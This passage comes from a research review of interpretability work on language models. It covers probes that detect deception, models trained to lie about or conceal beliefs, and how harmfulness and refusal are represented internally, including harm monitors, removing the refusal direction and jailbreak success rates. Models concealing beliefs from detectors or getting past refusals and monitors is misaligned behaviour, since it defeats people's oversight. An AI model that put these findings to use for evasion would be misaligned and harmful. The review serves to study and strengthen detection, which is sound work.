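Adding the persona and knowledge directions together gave a better average ranking than an instruction-pair probe at the same layer in all four models, though both were near chance in Qwen. The detectors were much weaker at a strict threshold. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of the honest replies in each data set, the extended persona direction in Llama did best, catching 47% of lies. The best detector caught 43% in Gemma, 23% in Mistral and 3% in Qwen. Setting the threshold this way also favors the detectors, since it requires honest examples from the same setting.

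### Verifying what a model believes

All these scores are valid only if the replies labelled as lies are in fact lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers often cannot establish this. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may have learned only a reflex, and may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. The paper compares it to a dog that whines at the door because whining has led to playtime, and that may have no idea what its owner will conclude. Changing the situation could help distinguish a reflex from an attempt to deceive. For instance, the owner could act sceptical and see whether the dog changes its behaviour.

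Role-play also makes lies hard to label, because a model told to play a liar may only be following an instruction in a fictional setting. A prompt can also change what the model believes. If a model says one thing in a neutral conversation and the opposite under pressure, the second prompt may have persuaded it, and its second answer would then be an honest mistake. Liars' Bench infers belief from neutral conversations, so it could label that answer a lie.

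Smith and colleagues consider replacing deception with a simpler target, statements that the model believes to be false. Researchers would not have to establish a motive, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues also warn that reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common inside the model. If so, a detector could pass every existing test but miss strategic deception, or fail those tests even though it detects strategic deception.

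Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they denied. For three of the families, the original researchers had checked only the models' behaviour. For models trained to conceal the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues used tasks that reveal the belief indirectly, such as translating a first-person sentence into French, where the ending of a verb can depend on the speaker's gender. One earlier model that was supposed to believe its user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

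They then trained 13 models of their own, based on two Qwen models, to state the hidden belief in their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its reply) and deny it in the reply. They discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. In the indirect tests, the gender models based on the older Qwen version assumed the intended gender 60% of the time on average, and those based on the newer one did so 78% of the time. The questions made gender relevant but didn't always require the model to assume one, so even a model with a firm belief would not reach 100%.

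On these better-verified lies, most detectors did much worse than on prompted ones:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the instruction-pair probe's fall comes from the threshold, since its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. A second language model that read both the reasoning and the reply reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but this test favoured it because every lie in the set had passed a check for visible evidence in the reasoning.

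Cooney and colleagues also tested whether the failures came from the training or from the subject of the lie. They put the gender secret in the prompt of an ordinary Qwen model that had not been trained to lie. The instruction-pair probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.5, no better than chance, so it fails on this kind of lie even when the lie comes from a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training to lie, not the secret itself, made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

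Using a model's written reasoning to verify that it lied is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To show that a reply is a lie, researchers must already be able to detect the belief behind it, so their test sets will favour lies that are detectable in at least one way. The data would exclude any lie where the model kept its belief out of its written reasoning.

Doubtful labels also affect the poor results on the harm-pressure questions. Cooney and colleagues had a language model review the answer key for Llama's multiple-choice replies, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A wrong key does not always mean a wrong label, since a model can lie about an answer it mistakenly believes. But when the key is wrong, a change of answer under pressure could be an unstable guess rather than a lie. The probe's score of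 0.41 on this set is therefore weak evidence that the model represents such lies differently.

### Several kinds of deception, or surface cues

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is inherently heterogeneous and recommend choosing a probe for each threat. Their results seem to support this, since probes trained on individual data sets are near-perfect and general probes fail on the same replies. But the same pattern would appear if each probe had only learned the wording of its own data set. To separate the two explanations, researchers need data in which deception is not correlated with its usual cues.

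von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this for eight probes from earlier work. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, which answered factual questions either as a normal assistant or in roles such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist. They then placed the true and the false answer after the same role description, so that the system prompt could not reveal which was which. Many of the probes failed this test.

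Three further tests set truth against one cue at a time:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the conversation reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- The character's belief: the prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but does not tell the model to say so.
- Compliance: the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction, such as using square brackets, and the right answer breaks it.

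Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests and separated true from false answers in the role-play data better than the other eight. All the probes were linear, so the main difference was the training data. This is good evidence that the earlier failures on role-played falsehoods came from the probes, since a single direction succeeded where they had failed.

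Whether that direction detects lying depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even when the role requires it, because a false claim can harm a user regardless of what produced it. By that standard, a probe should flag the flat-earther, though a monitor meant to catch only intentional deception should not. Some alarms that other researchers call false would therefore be correct under this definition, but an alarm on an honest reply or an ordinary story would still be an error.

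Results from pooled training also support a shared signal, at least for some lies. In Llama, Al Zami and colleagues' probes trained on one data set averaged 0.758 on the others when the knowledge reports were left out. Probes trained on all but one data set averaged 0.915 on the held-out one. Azizian and colleagues' truth probes had failed this kind of test. However, most of Al Zami and colleagues' data sets instruct or encourage the model to lie, so the probes may be detecting that encouragement.

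The same study also gives reason to doubt that even the shared signal represents deception. A direction that contrasts flatterers and yes-men with blunt critics, and includes no deceptive role, averaged 0.936 on the same data sets, slightly above the extended persona direction's 0.917. Flattery and lying may both involve telling people what suits the situation, or the flattering and deceptive roles may share a manner of speaking. Steering gives some support to the second explanation. Adding the extended persona direction in 27 scenarios lowered Llama's rate of disclosing an unfavourable fact from 48% to 20%, but its answers also took on the deceptive characters' style.

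The surface-cue explanation best accounts for the false alarms on fiction, the reversals on denials and the failures in role-play, because in each case researchers identified a cue and changed or controlled it. It accounts less well for the results of the "did you lie?" probe, which detected the gender secret when a prompt produced it but did much worse on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe for each of those models, so a general shift in the activations doesn't obviously explain the drop. The training may have produced a different internal process, or the models may have lacked the belief in some conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe has no similar reported failures, but they tested it on facts about the world, so we don't know whether it would detect a model's lies about its own knowledge or plans.

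## Intervention tests that separate harmfulness from refusal

Most of the probe tests on lying only read activations. For harmfulness and refusal, Zhao and colleagues also changed each signal while the model was running and recorded the model's output. Their results, and later attempts to repeat them, suggest that many chat models first represent a request as harmful, and that this representation then influences whether they refuse.

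### Where the two signals appear

When Zhao and colleagues left out the tokens that chat software adds after a request, models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token before the reply. The model has access to the whole request at both positions.

Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, so the model's mistakes are the most informative cases. Zhao and colleagues defined one cluster of activations from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to:

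| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers a harmful request | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| The model refuses a harmless request | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

Activations at the end of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while those just before the reply group by whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where activations for both kinds of mistake (accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones) grouped by harmfulness in every model.

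A wrongly refused request can be closer to the harmless cluster than to the harmful one and still have a raised harm signal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) scored the harmless XSTest questions for harmfulness. Questions that models refused scored higher on average than those they answered, but lower than truly harmful requests. Some false refusals may therefore begin with a slightly raised harm signal.

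Zhao and colleagues raise a second possible explanation for the grouping just before the reply. The activations there might still represent harmfulness, and the model might refuse a harmless request because it has misclassified it as harmful by that point. Comparing clusters cannot rule this out.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction as a difference in means at the end of the request, and the refusal direction in the same way at the last token before the reply. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show that the directions do different things. If a harm signal feeds a refusal signal, strengthening either should produce more refusals.

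To separate harmfulness from refusal, an intervention test needs a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it call for different words. In the reply inversion task, the prompt states what a user wants and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. In ordinary conversation, "Certainly" often begins a helpful reply and "No" often begins a refusal, so the task reverses the usual link between harmful requests and refusal words.

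Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction to a request for a cake recipe makes the model refuse in ordinary conversation but answer "Certainly" in the inversion task. This is strong evidence that the direction affects the model's judgement of harm, because a change in that judgement explains both effects. A vector that only promoted refusal words would have left the answer at "No", and one that only promoted agreement would not have caused refusals.

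The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake to mean that the model still judges the request harmless. But the refusal direction might promote the word "No" so strongly that the model would give that answer whatever it judged. The bomb example supports this explanation, since adding the refusal direction there changes a correct "Certainly" to "No". If that answer reflected the model's judgement, the refusal direction would be making bomb-making seem harmless. The direction more likely promotes "No" in both cases, in which case the answers reveal little about the model's judgement.

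A reader of the online summary that Zhao and colleagues posted asked whether the "refusal rate" in their chart was the share of "No" answers. If so, the reader argued, steering had failed to produce a refusal, because a model that replies "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. This objection might undermine the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal.

The authors confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They explained that the "refusal direction" is named for its effect, which is mainly to make the model produce words that express refusal. Whether those words decline a request depends on the context. They agreed that it would be interesting to know whether models represent declining to answer as a separate concept. When the reader asked what would happen if the prompt did not require one of the two words, the authors thought the results could be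 mixed, with some replies declining to answer and others saying something like "No".

This exchange casts more doubt on the name "refusal direction" than on the separation between harmfulness and refusal. Even if the vector mainly promotes certain words, it still differs from one that changes the model's judgement of harm. To test whether the refusal vector also changes that judgement, researchers could have the model answer with words unrelated to refusal, such as "red" for harmful and "blue" for harmless. If the vector only promotes refusal words, adding it should not favour either colour.

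The harmfulness direction changes both the judgement of harm and the rate of refusal, so the reply inversion results are not a double dissociation. They fit a chain in which the harm signal feeds the refusal signal. In such a chain, changing refusal should not affect the judgement of harm, but the "No" answers can't confirm this.

### What remains after removing refusal

If refusal comes after the judgement of harm, a model that has lost its refusal direction should still represent harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested this in four families of models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each family included a base model, a chat model, and a copy of the chat model whose refusal direction had been removed by other people. A harm direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests worked about equally well in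 the chat model and the altered copy, with AUROCs that differed by no more than 0.003.

This shows that information about harm survives, but not that the model can still use it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tests this by asking models moral questions. In the open 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero, while accuracy on the moral questions changed by only two percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%. Removing random directions left it at about 75%, so refusal and moral judgement seem to share some of their representation in this model. Because moral judgement covers more than harm, this is an indirect test of whether refusal and harm are separate.

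The same paper also tested the reverse effect in OLMo-3. Removing a direction for moral judgement at one layer raised refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests, while removing random directions changed no refusals. Removing the refusal direction at that layer had no detectable effect on moral judgement. These results are consistent with a causal chain from judgement to refusal. The judgement direction may also lie close to some other part of the refusal mechanism, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

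A large angle between a harm direction and a refusal direction is weak evidence that a model represents harm and refusal separately. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction from the tokens of the prompt with one from the last token before the reply, the position Arditi and colleagues used to find their refusal direction. The two were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.3), even though both came from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Each still detected harm well when applied to the activations used for the other, with average AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.94.

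Erasure gave a similar result. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction and fitted a new one to the same token, AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40. When the new direction was fitted to the prompt tokens instead, AUROC changed by at most 0.02. The two positions therefore hold information about harm along different directions. Llorente-Saguer concludes that we cannot tell from these measurements whether the directions capture two features or two views of one feature. The same caution applies to the cosine of 0.1 in Llama 2, and the steering results are better evidence for a separation.

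### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the same chain among sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using seven categories of harmful request. For each category, they took the features most similar to the refusal direction in every layer and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the reply.

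Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for all seven categories. Changing these shared features affected refusal more than changing the features that appeared in only some of the sets. Yeo and colleagues therefore called the shared ones refusal features and the others harm features. This split fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do.

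They then multiplied the activations of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the tokens just before the reply. They also measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot help with that". As a control, they did the same with a random set of features 100 times as large:

| Model | Features changed | Fall in refusal features | Fall in the probability of "I" |
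|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

The harm features clearly influence refusal, but the method may make the separation look cleaner than it is. Because the labels depend on how many categories a feature appears in, a general harm feature that is active on every kind of dangerous request would be labeled a refusal feature. Yeo and colleagues may therefore have separated category-specific features from shared ones, a distinction that only partly matches the one between harm and refusal.

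All the candidate features were also chosen for their similarity to the refusal direction. Multiplying a harm feature by −3 pushes the activation the opposite way instead of just switching the feature off, so it may also subtract some of the refusal direction. Random features do not control for this. A better control would use features that are equally similar to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the candidates in this way may be suboptimal and that their small sets may have left out relevant features.

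### Repeating the tests on other models

Attempts to repeat reply inversion have had mixed results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 23% in the first run but none in a second, which compared the harm direction with random directions of equal length and found that the harm direction pushed answers towards "safe". The causal claim therefore rests on the Qwen result. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.16, but the paper reports no reply inversion test for that model.

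Whether the harmfulness and refusal directions look separate also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 and close to right angles at layer 27. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 could conclude that the model has a single signal. *HARC* found separable directions in five model families, and Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern to Llama.

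Chua and colleagues then trained models to link the harmfulness and refusal signals, so that both would rise on harmful requests and neither would rise on harmless ones. If a weak link between the signals causes some of the models' mistakes, this training should reduce both harmful compliance and false refusals. In Llama, average compliance with four sets of disguised harmful requests fell from 43% to 9%, and false refusals on XSTest fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary training on the same data reduced harmful compliance to 16% but raised false refusals to 23.9%. This comparison suggests that linking the signals helped beyond the effect of seeing more examples of refusal.

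Weng and colleagues examined when models acquire the harmfulness and refusal signals, using 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes could already detect harmful requests in the base models, and post-training did not consistently improve detection. But in all 18 pairs, post-training strengthened the tendency of the small networks inside the layers to promote refusal words on harmful requests. They measured this by converting the activation before and after each component into word probabilities and comparing refusal words with words that begin a compliant reply.

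*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* supports the same conclusion by comparing directions in OLMo-3 before and after post-training. The cosine similarity was 0.76 for moral content but only 0.155 for refusal. Sampling noise cannot explain the low figure, because directions from separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly. The model seems to have learned about moral content from ordinary text and acquired most of its refusal mechanism later.

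In six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, Weng and colleagues could detect harm throughout the written reasoning, although less well in the middle. The feed-forward networks' contribution to refusal words stayed small until just before the answer began, then rose sharply. The rise was similar with reasoning switched off. Changing attention outputs in earlier layers shifted the balance between refusal and compliance words. Restoring the original outputs of later feed-forward networks removed much of that shift, so attention affects the balance largely through those networks.

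This measure of refusal has the same weakness as the "No" answers because it tracks words. Refusal might be settled midway through a model's reasoning, in a sentence such as "this request is unsafe", before the words that begin a refusal become likely. The late rise shows when the model is about to write a refusal, which could be well after refusal was settled.

### Monitoring the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues used their harmfulness clusters to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by which cluster its activation is closer to. Latent Guard far outperformed Llama Guard 3 on persuasion prompts that had already got past the model's refusals. A monitor based on the refusal signal would probably do badly on such prompts.

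On plainly worded requests, the ranking reverses. Llorente-Saguer tested both monitors on direct harmful requests and on harmless ones, including XSTest questions:

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's harm direction, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |

Llorente-Saguer's main tests used much smaller models than Zhao and colleagues did, which may partly explain Latent Guard's lower score. The results still suggest that a harm signal is most useful alongside a separate safety model, because each can catch requests that the other misses.

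Some requests written to avoid a refusal lower the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely in place, while others lower both. A monitor that reads only the request would miss those that lower both. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal often rose again over the first 32 tokens of the reply, once the model had begun to produce harmful content, so monitoring the reply too may help.

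Combining the harm and refusal signals can also work better than using either alone. Weng and colleagues used them to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both before the model replied. They tested this on requests that had got past the model's refusals, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests that the model had refused. The average error rate was 30% with both signals, 35% with the refusal signal alone and 38% with the harm signal alone.

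A monitor should also keep working after further training. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful requests had little effect on their internal harm signal, but larger changes in training can move the direction. Llorente-Saguer found that the harm directions of the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 were 73 degrees apart. At a 1% false alarm rate, the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful requests in the chat model, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the chat model. In the other three families, the base model's direction lost at most 0.01 in AUROC on the chat model. Developers therefore need to retest the monitor after post-training and might have to refit it, which takes about 100 labelled examples of each kind.

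## Direction comparisons across kinds of harm and kinds of refusal

Most tests that separate harmfulness from refusal compute one direction for each from a mix of many kinds of request. Averaging over fraud, violence and hate speech produces a direction even if the model represents the three differently. To check whether it does, researchers have computed and compared separate directions for as many as 55 kinds of harm and 11 kinds of refusal.

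### Fifty-five harm probes with nearly the same weights

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons, in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They measured how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors span. At every layer except the second-to-last, a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length.

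If 55 vectors have equal lengths and every pair has the same cosine *c*, the main dimension's share of the energy is

(1 + 54*c*) / 55

A share of 95% therefore corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95, so the 55 probes were nearly identical. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that harmfulness directions can vary from one risk category to another, while refusal directions are more consistent.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is the harmless data. Shah and colleagues trained each of their 55 probes to separate ten harmful prompts from the same ten harmless ones, which came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Every probe could therefore use any feature that distinguished those ten prompts from the harmful ones, including length or phrasing. For difference-in-means directions, a cosine of 0.95 requires only that the harmless average be about 4.4 times as far from the centre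 of the harm categories as each category is. Ten prompts from an unrelated source could plausibly be that far away.

The probes' highest-scoring words support the same conclusion. Shah and colleagues scored the words in a collection of web text and listed the top ten for several probes. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 shared nine words, including "the", "spokesman", "precise" and "Halifax". The probes also generalised poorly. When a positive result from any of the 55 probes counted as a detection, they distinguished a new set of harmful requests from school mathematics problems with an average accuracy of only 65%.

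Activations can carry information about harm along more than one dimension even when the probe weights occupy only one. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%. The new probes also resembled one another, and one dimension held at least 84% of their energy at every layer. The harmful and harmless prompts therefore differed along at least two shared directions, and further rounds might have found more.

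When Shah and colleagues grouped the 55 weight vectors automatically, the groups matched the data set's own broader categories no better than chance. The model may sort harms differently from people. But each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts, so apart from the part the probes share, the weight vectors may be mostly noise, which would not match any categories.

Steering gave mixed results. Pushing Llama's activations away from the main direction nearly eliminated harmful replies to one standard set of harmful prompts and cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak method from 94% to 50%. Against a Qwen model, the jailbreak method always succeeded, with or without steering. The Llama result is also surprising if the main direction represents harmfulness. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adding harmfulness made models refuse, so subtracting it should if anything make harmful requests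 seem more acceptable. The main direction may track something other than the model's judgement of the request, such as a tendency to write harmful text.

### Larger samples and better baselines

Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, computed a difference-in-means direction for each of seven kinds of harm, using up to 1,000 training prompts per kind. They did this in 39 versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B, saved at different stages of its training. The directions stayed distinct but related. Violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and other non-violent crime formed a tight cluster. Privacy violations lay furthest from the rest, with hate speech and discrimination in between.

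With this many prompts, the pattern is unlikely to be sampling noise, but wording probably helps explain it. The untrained model, which cannot have had a concept of harm, already showed the same broad arrangement. The harm directions also reached AUROCs of about 0.9 near the start of training. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, these early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then recovered as training went on. The trained model therefore represents something beyond particular words, but the distance between two categories' directions still reflects both their meaning and their typical wording. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one helps show how much the wording contributes.

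All seven directions also used the same harmless Alpaca prompts as a baseline, which makes them look more alike. The directions for Reblitz-Richardson's moral categories, which had separate baselines, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.26. That figure may not carry over from moral sentences to harmful requests, but it suggests that a modest shared component is more plausible than the near-identity of the 55 probes. Yeo and colleagues' autoencoder results are consistent with this, since some features were common to seven harm categories and others were specific to a few.

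Zhao and colleagues suggest that category-specific harm signals could help explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to accept unsafe requests in one area makes it behave badly in others. Such training might weaken a refusal signal shared by all areas but leave the separate harm signals intact. They leave this idea for future work.

Harm can be divided by behaviour as well as by topic. *HarmThoughts (2026)* labels individual sentences in models' written reasoning by what the model is doing, for example whether it is still rationalising a harmful request or has begun to carry it out. In four models, these types of behaviour seemed to have distinct directions. Directions for topics such as fraud, violence and privacy would not necessarily capture these differences in behaviour.

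Even a single category can have different directions at different layers. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared social media posts about self-harm with control posts in four models. Directions from neighbouring layers had cosines of 0.76 to 0.92 with each other, while directions from the first third of a network had cosines of 0.14 to 0.38 with those from the last third. A researcher who chose the best layer separately for self-harm and for violence could therefore mistake a difference between layers for a difference between harms.

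### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests, such as a request to transcribe a recording they cannot hear. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Seven concern content, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four concern requests that the model cannot properly answer because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability it lacks, or treat the model as a person.

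For each kind, Joad and colleagues took 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that do not, and computed the difference in means just before the reply. They describe the typical cosine between two kinds as 0.4 to 0.6. Their full results for Gemma are more spread out, with 18 of the 55 pairs in that range, 26 above it and 11 below. Much of the spread comes from the difference between the two groups:

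| Kinds compared | Pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Both about content | 21 | 0.71 |
| Both about unanswerable requests | 6 | 0.64 |
| One of each | 28 | 0.42 |

Sampling noise cannot account for these differences. When Joad and colleagues drew new sets of prompts for the same kind of refusal, the average cosine similarities between the resulting directions were 0.96 to 0.99. The high similarity among content refusals fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that refusal directions are fairly similar across risk categories.

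The average of 0.42 between the groups is weak evidence that they have anything in common. Of the 11 kinds, all but the one built from XSTest, which supplied its own harmless prompts, drew them from the same pool. Without XSTest the average is 0.47, about what sharing those prompts could produce for unrelated groups.

Harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses seem to differ from both the harmless requests it answers and the harmful ones it refuses. Joad and colleagues computed one direction from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones, and another from answered harmless prompts to refused harmless ones. The average cosine between the two was about 0.10, although repeated estimates of each direction agreed well. This matches Maskey and colleagues' finding that wrongly refused requests lie among answered ones. It is harder to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' result that such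 requests group with refused harmful ones just before the reply, though they studied other models.

The directions for different kinds of refusal could also differ because their prompts are about different subjects. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the prompts by subject and found that every kind covered many subjects, with politics and law appearing in all 11. They also had a language model rewrite some of the prompts to invite another kind of refusal while keeping the same subject. They then computed new directions from these prompts and used them to steer Gemma on 50 harmful requests. When the direction came from safety prompts rewritten as requests for something the model cannot do, 26 replies cited the model's limitations, compared with 6 without steering. In the other five tests, the number of replies giving the intended reason rose by at most 7 or fell slightly. The direction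 can therefore depend on the reason for refusing, but the evidence comes mainly from one of the six tests.

### Steering at different strengths

Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions while the model answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. In their main results for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of each set. They conclude that the directions act like a single control knob. If the directions controlled separate refusals, adding the one for incomplete requests should not make a model refuse to help with a crime.

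At that strength, Gemma refused almost everything, so differences between directions could hardly appear. An appendix gives results for weaker steering. Here are six of the directions, at strength 30 in Gemma and 1.0 in Llama (the scales differ between the models):

| Direction added | Gemma refuses harmful | Gemma refuses harmless | Llama refuses harmful | Llama refuses harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
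| Incomplete requests | 92% | 38% | 46% | 30% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 95% | 38% | 55% | 31% |
| Requests beyond its abilities | 91% | 38% | 52% | 31% |
| Help with crimes | 98% | 66% | 60% | 31% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 98% | 82% | 58% | 31% |
| General safety | 97% | 59% | 58% | 31% |

At the same strength, the directions differ widely in how many harmless prompts they make Gemma refuse. This seems to be mostly because some directions have a stronger effect per unit of strength. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person at strength 60, Gemma refused 100% of harmful and 66% of harmless prompts, almost the same as with the crime direction at strength 30. The directions therefore look alike when they are matched by false refusals instead of by strength. But Gemma refused 89–97% of harmful prompts even at strength 10, so the directions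 had little room to differ on those.

Llama gives a better test, because without steering it refused only 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. At strength 1.0, the seven content directions raised refusals of harmful prompts to 56–60%, while the other four raised them to only 46–55%. Both groups raised refusals of harmless prompts to about 30–34%. Content directions therefore seem slightly more selective at low strength, but this difference disappears when the model refuses everything. The gaps are small for 100 prompts, although the same ordering appeared at strength 0.75.

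In Qwen, adding the direction for incomplete requests had little effect. The model refused 50% of harmful and 47% of harmless prompts, close to the 50% that Joad and colleagues give for the model without steering. The directions' shared effect on refusal is therefore not quite universal, even at the steering strengths used in the main results.

Ablation also suggests that the 11 kinds of refusal do not all depend on the same signal. Removing a direction derived from safety refusals weakened refusals of harmful content much more than refusals of unanswerable requests.

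### Changes in the wording of refusals

The directions differ more clearly in the reasons the model gives for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old woman, Gemma normally replies that theft is wrong. Adding the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it did not understand the question, while adding the direction for requests beyond its abilities made it reply that it had no body and could not steal anything.

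Joad and colleagues had a language model classify 25 steered replies for each direction. In Gemma, two of the directions for unanswerable requests produced replies that always cited the model's limitations, and all seven content directions mostly produced appeals to safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the direction for questions that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals, as the content directions did.

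Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested whether a direction can change the wording of a refusal that would have happened anyway. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", which Gemma also declines to answer. They fitted one direction to separate harmful requests from ordinary questions and another to separate questions about the model from ordinary ones. The cosine between the two directions was 0.25.

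That figure is uncertain because each direction came from only ten prompts of each type in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where a classifier can separate almost any two small groups. The direction also depended heavily on the method used to find it. For harmful and ordinary prompts, the trained classifier's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 with the difference in means computed from the same kinds of prompt.

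To check whether the ordinary questions had created the difference, Khindkar and Povarova also trained a classifier to distinguish harmful prompts directly from self-referential ones. It separated the two groups perfectly in cross-validation, with average scores of +81 and −78, and the ordinary questions fell in between at about +3. The two groups therefore differ even without the ordinary questions as a shared baseline. But the classifier may have detected only that one group asks about weapons and drugs while the other asks about the model, which need not involve refusal.

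The steering test added the difference in means between harmful and ordinary prompts to Gemma's activations for ten self-referential questions. Words and phrases such as "harmful", "illegal" and "I cannot provide" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same length. Gemma still declined more than 80% of the time. Before steering, it responded to a request for its safety guidelines by introducing itself as an AI assistant. After steering, it said it could not give out information that might be used to harm others.

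After steering, all ten replies contained such phrases, up from five, so a few unusual replies do not explain the increase. However, steering may trigger one standard safety reply rather than change style in general. The word list includes stock refusal phrases, and two of the three sample replies begin with the same two sentences even though they answer different questions. Steering may also have affected the decision to refuse by turning some evasions into outright refusals. Khindkar and Povarova's main measure would not show this change because it counts evasive answers as refusals. In a separate test without steering, a language model judged 35% of Gemma's replies to self-referential questions to be evasions.

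The reverse test, adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests, had a smaller effect. It raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe the difference between the two directions as roughly tenfold, but the increases were 7.8 in the first test and 2.5 in the reverse test, a ratio of about three, and they were measured with different word lists. In their ablation tests, removing autoencoder features linked to one kind of refusal mainly weakened that kind, but for self-referential questions the model mostly switched to evasion and disclosed little more.

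### Shared and specialised features

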